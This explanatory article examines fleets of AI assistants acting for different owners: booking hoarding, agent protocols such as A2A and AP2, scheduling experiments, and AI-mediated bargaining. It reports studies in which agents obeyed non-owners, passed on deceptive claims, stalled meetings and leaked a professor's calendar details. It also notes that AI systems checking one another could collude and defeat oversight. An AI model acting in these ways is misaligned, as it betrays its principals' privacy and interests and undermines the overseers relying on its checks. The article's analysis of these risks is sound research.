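# Societies of AI assistants: whether competition and cooperation among agents with different owners stabilise or destabilise society

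## What a society of AI assistants is and what stability means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, booking, buying or editing files, rather than only answering questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In 2026, technology companies began selling agents to the public as personal assistants, and these assistants now share online shops, booking systems, inboxes and calendars with other people's assistants. A society of agents is a group of many agents that act for different principals and affect one another. Researchers disagree about whether such a society would make the shared systems people rely on more stable or more fragile, and much of the disagreement comes from treating several different situations as one.

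Suppose a town has forty restaurant tables free on a Friday evening, and twenty people each ask an AI assistant to book a table for two. An assistant could book one table, or it could book five in different restaurants so that its user can decide at the last minute and cancel the other four. Few people would bother to do this by telephone, but software can make the extra bookings with almost no effort. Once eight assistants have done it, all forty tables are taken. The other twelve people have nowhere to eat, while thirty-two tables stand empty until the cancellations arrive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a more extreme version in which a single assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes. The example is low-stakes, as the survey says, but medical appointments and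 seats on a flight have the same structure. In all these cases, people can go without even if nothing malfunctions.

### Agents, principals and owners

Delegation means that a principal hands over a task together with some discretion about how to do it. That discretion makes an assistant useful, but it also allows the assistant to do things the principal didn't expect. In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, described setting up an agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms meant for agents. He later found that, without being told to, it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. Programs have discretion to different degrees, and Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they concede that the boundary is not always clear.

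Who owns the agents matters more here than how many there are. A company may run a thousand agents at once to write software or answer customers, either for speed or so that some can fail without stopping the work. These agents have one principal and, at least in theory, one goal. If two of them get in each other's way, the owner has made a mistake and has the motive and authority to correct it. The twenty assistants in the restaurant case have twenty principals, and none of them can limit every assistant to one table. The restaurants, the booking platform, a regulator or a coordinator would have to do that. A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request and decides for all of them.

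This is also why better-behaved assistants are not enough to guarantee stability. Much AI safety research is about making one system do what its principal wants, and every assistant in the restaurant case does that. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict if the principals want incompatible things.

### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

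Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for people aged 18 and over, on 8 September 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It books, buys and negotiates on its user's behalf (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). As for use, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that just over 3 million people a week give Muse at least one prompt and over 4 million use it in some way, based on internal Meta data from the weeks after the launch.

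OpenAI's competing assistant, Dots, also appeared in September, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened it to those paying $20 and extended it to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Computing costs had delayed the wider release. According to OpenAI, one of its newer models does the harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh of the cost of the model it had used before, so cost is becoming less of a limit on how many agents people run and how much booking and messaging each agent does.

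People can also run an assistant without subscribing to one. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps and relies on an outside language model of the user's choice. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and by March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars work like public bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. OpenClaw matters because any remedy that depends on Meta or OpenAI changing how their assistants behave would not affect it.

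None of these figures measures how often one person's assistant deals with another's. Muse probably still handles most requests by dealing with a website or a person. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, though already at work in financial trading. User numbers have grown a great deal since then, and encounters between agents with different owners have surely grown with them, but there is no public count of these encounters.

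### Four ideas from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Four of its ideas recur throughout this subject, and the restaurant case illustrates all of them.

An externality is a good or bad effect that a choice has on people who had no part in it. When an assistant holds four spare restaurant tables, the externality is that some diners cannot get in.

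A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Driving on the left in Britain is an example, because a driver who alone switches to the right gains nothing and risks a crash. Driving on the right in France is also a Nash equilibrium, and the concept by itself gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by taking more, yet all lose if everyone does. Suppose an assistant that hoards spare tables makes its own user better off by *b* and the other users worse off by a total of *c*, spread evenly among them, with *c* larger than *b*. Hoarding then benefits an assistant's own user by *b* whatever the other assistants do. But if every assistant hoards, each user gains *b* and loses *c* to the hoarding of others, ending up with *b* − *c*, which is negative. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, every user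 ends up at −2, and an assistant that gives up its spare tables alone takes its user down to −3. Hoarding by all is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though every user would be at 0 if no assistant hoarded.

Anti-coordination is a situation in which parties do well by choosing differently from one another, as drivers do when there are two roads into town. Suppose two assistants are each trying to book a table, and two equally good restaurants have one table left each. Both users eat if the assistants choose different restaurants. If each assistant picks at random, they choose the same restaurant half the time. If both run on the same model and rank the restaurants in the same order, they collide every time, although neither has taken more than its share. A limit of one booking per person would prevent hoarding but not this collision. The vocabulary is useful mainly because it distinguishes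 these two problems.

### Stability, efficiency and fairness

Stability is a shared system's ability to keep working and to recover after a shock. Efficiency is the total benefit the system yields, and fairness concerns who gets it. Writers on AI agents often use words such as "cooperative" or "beneficial" without distinguishing the three, which makes their results hard to compare.

Each needs its own measure. One can measure stability by how often a system survives a given number of rounds, how large a shock it can absorb, or how long it takes to return to normal. GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, uses the first measure. Language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution over repeated rounds, and a run fails if the resource collapses from overuse. According to a summary by Hammond and colleagues, the test covered 15 models, and even the most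 advanced had a survival rate of only 54%. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest, but the method is still good.

To measure efficiency, one can add up how far each principal got what it wanted and compare the total with the best attainable. In the restaurant case, eight people eat where twenty could have, so the system delivers 40% of what was possible. To measure fairness, one can look at how the worst-off user fares, or check whether people who pay for a faster assistant get a table more often than people who have no assistant. The choice between these goals already arises in practice for language models. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that models dividing up resources over long tasks often sacrificed equality for efficiency.

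The three don't always go together. A restaurant booking system might run smoothly for years while the same well-equipped users get the best tables every week, which would be stable but unfair. Bank deposits show a sharper tension, between efficiency and stability. Many savers leave money in accounts that pay little because moving it is a nuisance. An assistant that moves it to the best rate overnight benefits its user and makes the market more efficient by forcing banks to compete. Hammond and colleagues warn that such "hyper-switching" could also end in a run on deposits, because a bank that had counted on its customers' inertia could lose much of its funding at once.

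A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee stability in this sense either. It means only that no one can do better by changing strategy alone, so people can be in equilibrium even while they fish a lake until it is empty.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents into three kinds, based on whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone would want them to cooperate.

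Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act in a way that achieves it. To show how easily this happens, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different rules of the road. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in America, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A second model described traffic scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training, even though each had learned a workable rule. The agents could not agree on a side beforehand, so the researchers expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communicating takes too many resources.

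Conflict, in their usage, is any case in which agents with different goals end up with one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Violence isn't required, so hoarded tables, emptied lakes and lawsuits count as well as wars. Greater ability is less reassuring here, because a more capable assistant that pursues its own user's interests may just be better at hoarding.

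Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms people outside the group. The standard example is sellers whose pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level. Collusion is also a concern outside markets, because several proposals for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check another, and these proposals fail if the two systems collude.

Whether competition or cooperation between agents is better for society depends on what the agents are competing for or cooperating on, and on who else is affected. Sellers' agents that compete for customers bring prices down, while users' agents that compete for fish or restaurant tables can exhaust the supply. Agents that cooperate may settle a dispute by searching through more possible compromises than human negotiators would, or by monitoring whether each side keeps its word. Hammond and colleagues count both among the ways AI could reduce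 conflict. The same abilities would also help a cartel reach and police an agreement.

The paper also lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that can cause any of the three failures largely regardless of what the agents want. It does not present the list as complete, and the items overlap.

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something another does not, such as the most its user would pay, and a deal that would have suited both falls through or rests on deception.
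- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: developers train, and users keep, the agents that win, and winning may favour traits nobody would have chosen.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
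- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on bargains, though an agent that can bind itself can also make a believable threat.
- Emergent agency: harmless systems in combination can acquire abilities or goals that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can use many agents at once, or compromise one agent to reach the others.

The paper has held up well as a catalogue of what can go wrong, and later work relies on it. It is a weaker guide to the overall balance of harms and benefits because, as it acknowledges, it almost entirely leaves out the benefits of such systems, including greater robustness and help for people in coordinating with one another. A long list of failure modes is not evidence that failures will outweigh the disputes these systems settle and the hours they save.

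### When a population of agents counts as a society

The word "society" can suggest more than a group of programs that interfere with one another. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean research university, proposed a demanding standard with four properties. For each property, they name a familiar system that lacks it.

Members must have individualised objectives, meaning goals that an agent can pursue even against the other agents or the system as a whole. These goals can be the same, as when traders all want profit. A team of agents that plan, write and review code for one owner does not qualify, because its members exist only to serve the common task. There must also be rules and governance, which determine what agents may do and see, how disputes are settled and what follows a violation. Agents that meet on the open internet through improvised channels don't meet this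 requirement if they have no interaction protocol (an agreed format for finding, messaging or paying one another) and nobody to settle disputes. Autonomy requires that the agents make the decisions themselves. The definition therefore excludes the trading algorithms on financial exchanges, which carry out fixed strategies, so at most the firms that run them form a society. The last property is scale and complexity. Three agents haggling over a price are too few, and a chatbot with a billion users also fails to qualify because its many copies have no lasting dealings with one another.

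By this standard, no society of AI agents exists yet. The nearest candidate may be Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. It has many agents that interact constantly, but Lee and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from its public posts how much the agents, rather than their users, decide what to write, or whether the agents have lasting goals of their own.

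A definition that requires common rules and considerable autonomy is probably too strict for questions of stability. Agents that share no rules have the least to stop them from hoarding, so it would be odd to exclude them for lacking rules. Trading algorithms with little autonomy can still disrupt a market. Hammond and colleagues include the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, among their historical cases. The broader definition, many agents with different principals whose actions affect one another, covers both kinds of agent.

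The four properties are more useful as scales than as criteria a system must meet, and Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn them into quantities that experiments can vary. Autonomy might be expressed as the range of actions a platform permits, or the frequency of its audits. The settings affect one another. Rules strict enough to prevent every abuse may leave the agents unable to do anything useful, and a rule that works for a few agents may fail with many. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking procedure that breaks down once agents learn to get in first by flooding the channel with messages.

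## How agents with different owners reach and bind one another

Suppose Maria, about to board a flight, asks her assistant to buy a two-person tent for no more than £150, delivered by Friday. An outdoor shop has its own agent for sales. The two programs come from different companies and have never dealt with each other. Maria's assistant has to find the shop's agent, each has to establish who the other is, and the shop needs evidence that Maria will stand by what her assistant agrees to. Interaction protocols standardise parts of this process.

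### The protocols and who runs them

Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as the shop's stock database. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another, and Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds proof that a user has authorised a purchase. MCP and A2A differ mainly in how much one side can see of the other. With MCP, a tool publishes a list of functions for the agent to call. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. Ghumare (2026) explains to developers in *A2A v1.0* that the requesting agent sees none of the other's tools, memory, model or plans, but gets a description, a task number and progress reports. That suits agents with different owners, since no shop would let a customer's software inspect its systems.

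MCP has spread widely. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), when they released the current version in July. Such counts include repeat and automatic downloads, so they don't show how many agents use MCP. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, two months later. The first stable version came out in March 2026. In August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The Agentic AI Foundation then had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

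More than 150 organisations back A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes one use on Huawei phones, where the built-in assistant, Celia, hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Different companies own the agents, but the agents all serve the same user, so this is a less demanding test of A2A than a purchase or a dispute would be.

Payment standards are less settled. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, 2026, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). A FIDO group with chairs from Visa and Mastercard is now writing payment specifications, starting from AP2 and a compatible Mastercard framework. On 6 October, Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart announced a Personal Agent Protocol, although Stripe and Shopify already take part in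 a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). The Personal Agent Protocol covers how a personal agent finds a company, opens a session and signs in, and the customer chooses whether the agent gets read-only or write access. Payments may be added later (Neely, 2026, *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*). For now, a shop that wants to deal with every assistant may have to support several standards.

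### One purchase, step by step

Maria's assistant starts from the shop's web address and looks at a fixed path on the site for a file called an agent card, which lists the shop agent's skills, how to connect to it and how to sign in. The card gives the connection methods in the shop's order of preference, and the assistant uses the first one it supports. If it supports none, contact ends there. Shops that use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online selling, publish a similar file in which they can declare support for AP2, but UCP activates that feature only if the other side supports it too. The shop writes the description of its own agent and can exaggerate, and Ghumare tells developers that the examples in it are closer to "product copy" than to documentation.

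The assistant next needs proof of the shop's identity. Since version 1.0, A2A has allowed a shop to cryptographically sign its card. By checking the signature, the assistant learns that the holder of the shop's key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't learn whether the shop is honest or whether a thief has the key. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of files, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with them, sometimes with hostile intent. The agents proved vulnerable to people who posed as someone else, and they sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners. The study describes eleven selected cases, which show that such failures happen but not how often. Signatures help against impostors but are less useful against misplaced obedience, because an agent may know exactly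 who is asking and still comply.

Maria's instruction then has to become something the shop can check. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, her assistant drafts two mandates, one stating what it may buy and the other stating the budget and the permitted means of payment. Maria sees and signs these limits on a separate screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model. The mandates are called "open" because there is no specific basket yet. They contain the assistant's public key so that another program cannot use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that the task allows. The weak point is the drafting, because if the assistant takes "Friday" to mean Friday of next week and Maria taps "approve" in the boarding queue, her valid signature will authorise the wrong date.

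The two agents can now exchange messages. The assistant's request opens a task, which can pause while the shop's agent waits for more information and which ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The shop's agent may use MCP to query the stock database. If that tool needs a manager to confirm a discount, it returns a request for input, and the agent repeats the call with the answer attached. The shop's agent then sends a quotation. By default the assistant's call stays open until the task ends or pauses, so it can time out if the reply is slow. A2A returns an error if an agent sends a message to a finished task, but the agent can still open a new task for an unnecessary message, such as a thank-you.

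To make an offer, the shop signs a checkout that lists the items and the price, say £140. The assistant compares it with Maria's limits and, since she is in the air, accepts by signing "closed" versions of both mandates with its own key. These contain a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, which would no longer match if the price changed by a penny. The shop checks the code and Maria's limits and returns a receipt that accepts or rejects the order. The assistant could use the same open mandates to accept several offers. To prevent this double spending, AP2 forbids it to create overlapping mandates unless the earlier attempt returned an error. But AP2 relies on the assistant to follow this rule while also treating it as a potential attacker, so a cautious payment firm would want its own check for repeats.

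The closed payment mandate goes to the firm that holds Maria's card details. If the purchase is within her limits, that firm releases a payment credential, and the shop's payment processor must confirm that it is for this checkout. Any of them can refuse. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework and asked for comments.

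Some well-known assistants avoid much of this by having a person approve or complete the purchase. Muse's users approve the total of every purchase in the chat, and for shops that don't use Stripe's Link payment service directly, Stripe issues a single-use card limited to that purchase. Since March, ChatGPT has sent buyers to the merchant's checkout or app to finish, according to the trade site Everything-PR. AP2 would let Maria's assistant pay while she is offline, but Muse and ChatGPT don't yet work that way.

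The record consists of the mandates and receipts, with hashes to show that they belong together. Anyone judging a complaint can check what Maria approved, what the shop offered and what her assistant accepted. AP2 does not cover how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the evidence. If the tent arrives on Saturday, somebody still has to decide whether Maria, the shop or the assistant's developer bears the loss. AP2's overview lists accountability among the problems that agent payments raise, and Neely likewise points out that the Personal Agent Protocol's rules on who may enter do not settle who is responsible for a mistake.

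### Readable promises and credible ones

Maria's purchase is an easy case because one basket and one payment cover most of what matters. Many useful agreements are about what an agent will do later, such as a promise to give up a scarce booking next month in return for one today. A message format lets the other agent read that promise, but its credibility depends on what the agent or its principal would lose by breaking it, such as a deposit or a reputation.

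The format also doesn't show whether an agreement is good for other people. Take the message "Let's settle on £80." If a buyer who offered £70 sends it to a seller who asked for £90, it is an ordinary compromise. If one shop sends it to another after competition between them has brought the price down to £70, it is an offer to fix prices, and every customer would pay £10 more. In both cases, the agents can have valid signatures and the task can be marked as completed. Verified identity even helps the shops fix prices, because each knows it is dealing with its real competitor and can keep proof of what the other agreed to, though an investigator could also use that proof. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which side of the market each agent is on and who else will pay the agreed price.

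The restaurant assistants that each hold five tables would pass these checks too. A free reservation involves no payment mandate, and each booking can be a valid request from an identified agent acting for a real user.

### Why honest agents fail to book a meeting

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington tested how well agents coordinate when they can message one another but have no shared rules of conversation. They gave OpenClaw agents their principals' calendars and asked them to arrange half-hour meetings. In one scenario, up to seven students each wanted a separate meeting with a professor. In the other, the professor needed a single time for a staff meeting with up to seven teaching assistants, whose courses left few times when everyone was free. One agent with access to all the calendars could have solved either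 problem. The researchers ran each configuration ten times. In some, every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in others one agent, usually the professor's, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Honest agents often failed to arrange meetings. At first each agent kept every conversation in a separate context, so when the professor's agent answered one teaching assistant, it could not see what another had just written. With this setup, the mixed group of models never arranged a staff meeting with three or more teaching assistants. The agents either kept negotiating without agreeing or recorded different times for different people. When the researchers put all of an agent's conversations into one context, nine of ten runs with seven teaching assistants succeeded, up from none.

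The shared context did not fix individual meetings, which went wrong for a different reason. The professor's agent gave out slots first come, first served, and turned later students away instead of moving an earlier booking. The agents were also bad at ending conversations. With GPT-5.4 on both sides, one student's agent and the professor's exchanged over a hundred messages per run because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements after making the booking.

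A group channel that delivered messages to everyone in the same order cut traffic in the staff-meeting scenario by a factor of 20 to 25 for GPT-5.4 and 3 to 10 for the mixed group. But the agents still did not take turns. New messages arrived while an agent was composing a reply and made the reply out of date. Because the agents tried to answer everything, those in larger groups talked over one another. The mixed group tended to succeed less often with the group channel than with separate messages and a shared context.

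With ten runs per configuration, a jump from zero to nine is unlikely to be chance, but a difference of one or two may be. The agents also had no instructions for conducting a conversation, and Chugh and colleagues acknowledge that general guidelines might reduce the endless thank-yous. Better models may also improve the figures, but even a better model cannot combine answers that the agent's software keeps in separate contexts.

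The researchers then made some agents faulty. One teaching assistant's agent replied promptly but always had an excuse. Nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone, so this agent often delayed the meeting beyond the requested week. With GPT-5.4, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with the others and then cancelled it. In another test, a student's agent falsely told the professor's agent that a conflicting appointment had been cancelled. The professor's agent sometimes acted on this claim even after noting that it was unverified. The models refused direct requests to lie, but neither this nor verified identity prevents such deception, because a student could give his own agent the falsehood as fact, and the agent passed it on.

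In a privacy test, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about the professor's availability on one weekday, then pooled the answers to reconstruct the week. In every run, with either choice of models, the professor's agent disclosed the names of calendar events as well as free times. Some attempts to reconstruct the whole week failed, but only because the agents passed on or recorded what they had learned incorrectly.

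### What two private calendars should reveal

Suppose Ana and Ben need an hour together on Thursday, and the possible times are 9, 10, 11, 2, 3 and 4 o'clock. Ana has a medical appointment at 9, a job interview at 2 and the school run at 4. Ben has a client at 10. They are both free at 11 and 3.

If their agents exchange whole calendars, they find those times at once, but Ben's agent learns about the interview. If they exchange only "free" and "busy", the interview stays private, though each agent still learns when the other person is busy. A more careful method is for Ana's agent to offer 10 or 3. Ben's agent accepts 3, and both record the meeting. Ben's agent has learned that Ana could do 10 or 3 but nothing about her other four slots, while Ana's agent knows only that Ben can do 3 and apparently didn't want 10. If neither time had suited Ben, Ana's agent would have offered 11, so this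 method sometimes takes an extra round.

So an agent should reveal only a few available meeting times, the length of the meeting and any deadline. It should not reveal the names of events or its reasons for refusing a time. A limit on what any one person can learn would not have protected the professor, because each student asked about only one day. The agent would have to track what it had disclosed to all the students combined, and even then it might not be able to distinguish students who were pooling answers from students who each wanted a meeting.

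Preferences are harder to handle because an agent can gain by exaggerating them. Suppose Ana values 3 o'clock at 5 points and 11 o'clock at 2, while Ben values 3 o'clock at 3 and 11 o'clock at 4. If both agents report honestly, they will choose 3 o'clock, which has a total of 8 points against 6. But if Ben's agent claims that 11 o'clock is worth 8 points to him, its apparent total rises to 10 and the agents choose it instead. Ben then gains one point and Ana loses three. Unless Ana's agent has reason to trust Ben's, it does better to exchange acceptable times than scores.

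### The proposed social harness

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and communications. Existing harnesses mainly support an agent's work for its own principal. Chugh and colleagues propose a second one, a "social harness" with five layers, to handle an agent's dealings with other people's agents.

- Identity: the harness signs every outgoing message, so that the recipient can verify which agent sent it and for whom.
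- Communication: groups get reliable, ordered messages. For steps with irreversible effects, the group settles who speaks next before any model starts composing.
- Personal firewall: the harness checks incoming messages against the sender's authority and the principal's policies. A student's agent could not cancel the professor's other appointments just by claiming that they were off.
- Shared norms: for important tasks, a formal contract sets out who may say what and when. In scheduling, it could require a reply to each proposal, fix how many people must attend and end the conversation after the booking.
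- Institutions: each agent keeps a signed, tamper-evident record of its conversations, which others can use to investigate misconduct and withdraw an offender's access.

Existing protocols supply some parts of the harness. A2A's signed cards help with identity, and AP2's mandates and receipts provide, for purchases only, part of what the proposed records would provide for all conversations. But A2A offers only one-to-one messages and leaves the rules of each negotiation to the agents. The full harness is still a proposal. The experiments measured failures without it, and the researchers leave open who would set its policies and how much the turn-taking and message checks would slow agents down. Contracts for common tasks look like the easiest place to start. Without any new institution to enforce them, a minimum attendance would have removed the gap that the stalling agent exploited, and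 a stopping rule would have ended the hundred-message exchanges.

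## Trade and bargaining between agents

People often leave disputes to the law, or let the more forceful side win, because negotiating would take more time and effort than the dispute is worth. The strongest argument that AI agents will stabilise society is that they could remove most of that effort. Two assistants might settle a quarrel over noise or parking in seconds, before anyone called the police or petitioned the council. The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1960 challenged the view that externalities always call for a tax or a regulation.

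### Coase's argument

Suppose Dan plans a party on Saturday and the law allows it. The party is worth $40 to him, so he would cancel it for any larger sum. His neighbour Ruth would pay up to $100 for a quiet night. If she pays him $70 to cancel, each of them ends up $30 better off than if the party had gone ahead. Their combined gain of $60 is the difference between the two values.

But bargaining also has costs. Ruth has to find out what Dan is planning, spend an awkward evening haggling and perhaps get the agreement in writing. If all this costs $70, which is more than the $60 the deal would create, Ruth puts up with the noise. If it costs $1, the deal goes through and leaves $59 to share.

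Now suppose the law gives Ruth a right to quiet instead. Dan would have to offer at least $100 for her permission, and the party is worth only $40 to him, so he doesn't ask. The night is therefore quiet under either law when bargaining is cheap, and the law only determines who pays. If bargaining costs $70, the law determines whether there is a party.

The Coase theorem states that people affected by an externality can negotiate an efficient solution privately if property rights are well defined and transaction costs are low (*Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, 2024). Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists the formal assumptions: the parties know each other's preferences, act rationally, value a right equally whether or not they already hold it, and bargain at no cost. Costless bargaining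 is the most controversial of these assumptions, and also the one AI agents could do most to satisfy.

### The case for cheap bargaining

Séb Krier (2025) makes the most ambitious version of the case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail and uses them to make huge numbers of tiny deals. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child might set a price for diesel lorries to enter the street. A lorry's agent would pay or take a detour, whichever cost less. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, the agents along it would drop their prices to zero.

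Krier contrasts this with a blunt rule in his old London neighbourhood, which barred cars from driving through at certain times and annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Under his scheme, a taxi could pay to cut through. He also expects agents to help people who are now too scattered to organise. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

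Krier argues that the state would still have to enforce contracts, define basic rights and prevent harms that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as the release of a pathogen. But he claims it could leave agents much of the detailed work of reconciling people's preferences.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), is more cautious and deals mainly with markets rather than disputes between neighbours. Agents may learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side complies, all at very little cost. An agent's time also costs little, so it can bargain with many sellers at once and keep going for months. In the paper's example, negotiations for a summer 2027 rental start in January 2026. Agents could also make better market designs practical. Some matching procedures require each person to rank a very large number of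 options, which few people would do by hand but an agent could do from a written description of someone's tastes.

AI agents that trade and bargain for people may not leave them better off overall. A job applicant gains from an AI-written cover letter, but when everyone sends more applications, employers spend more on screening them and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may also respond to better-informed shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers mostly persisted after the internet made searching easier, although many economists had expected them to disappear.

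The idea has already attracted public research funding. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, treats the collapse of transaction costs as already under way. Krier's essay has helped inspire a community experiment, described in the Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, in which agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. One reader of the essay commented on the Cosmos Institute's site that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it. If so, transaction costs are not the only reason neighbours don't pay each other for quiet.

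### Private information

In the example, everyone knew that quiet was worth $100 to Ruth and the party was worth $40 to Dan. Real neighbours know only their own figure, and both gain by misstating it. Ruth wants to seem nearly indifferent to noise so that Dan will accept a small payment, while Dan wants to seem devoted to his party so that she will offer a larger one.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller make every worthwhile deal and no others, if each knows only their own valuation of the item and neither can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists. The proof assumes that both must be willing to take part and that nobody outside subsidises them. It does not depend on transaction costs, so the limit applies even to agents that can bargain for free.

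How much is lost depends on the case. Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Ruth's agent submits a sealed offer and Dan's submits a sealed asking price. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they deal at the midpoint between the two. In one equilibrium, Ruth's agent offers two-thirds of her value plus $8.33, and Dan's asks for two-thirds of his plus $25. With the original values, Ruth's agent offers $75, Dan's asks for $51.67, and she pays him $63.33 to cancel the party. If quiet is worth $60 to her and the party $45 to him, her agent offers $48.33 and his asks for $55, so they make no deal, although one would have left them $15 better off in total.

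With this procedure, the agents miss every deal that would create less than $25, which is about 44% of the worthwhile ones. These deals are the least valuable, so the parties still obtain about 84% of the possible gains on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better when values are spread in this way. Private information therefore prevents Krier's vision from being fully realised, but cheap agents could still settle many disputes that people now leave unresolved.

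One reply is that agents can disclose information more selectively than people can. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that employers and applicants commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, so that a question about maternity leave reveals nothing about the person behind it. That works for facts such as an employer's leave policy, but only Ruth knows her $100 figure, and she can tell her own assistant that it is $60. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a remedy that does not require people to disclose what they know. It bases payments on how far each participant's action departs from the market average and on outcomes that everyone can observe. This would suit emissions from many factories better than a single Saturday party.

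### Groups, starting rights and wealth

Even easy bargaining can fail when many people share the benefit. Suppose Dan has ten neighbours who each value quiet at $10. Together they could easily pay him $50 to be quiet, but each does best if the other nine pay. Negotiating faster doesn't change that. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises this kind of objection to giving every worker an AI agent that bargains with employers. In the paper, firms that automate harm one another through the product market, and a deal between one firm and its own workers cannot fix that. Firms could in theory agree among themselves, but each would gain by staying out of the agreement, even if negotiating took no time or effort.

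Krier considers the related case of a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in an area. Each owner privately names a minimum, and software turns these into one offer with a common price. He argues that inflating one's minimum would not raise one's payment. That is true of most owners, but not of the one with the highest minimum, which sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000. The common price then has to be at least $10,000 each, but the third owner can claim $15,000 and get it if the project is worth at least $45,000 to the developer. Krier also proposes a recurring tax on the price that each owner names, which deals with this problem better because owners who exaggerate pay more tax.

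Bargaining also requires people to know who has which rights at the start. If nobody knows whether Dan may play loud music until midnight, Ruth won't pay for quiet that she may already be entitled to, and Dan won't sell it cheaply. Krier accepts that a society has to choose these rights collectively. He would start from those that courts have worked out over centuries and let elected bodies revise them. This works well for noise but less well for newer disputes. In another of his examples, a health insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits and offers a lower premium if the customer's agent discourages sugary purchases. Whether this is a discount or a charge for privacy depends on whether the insurer was already entitled to the data.

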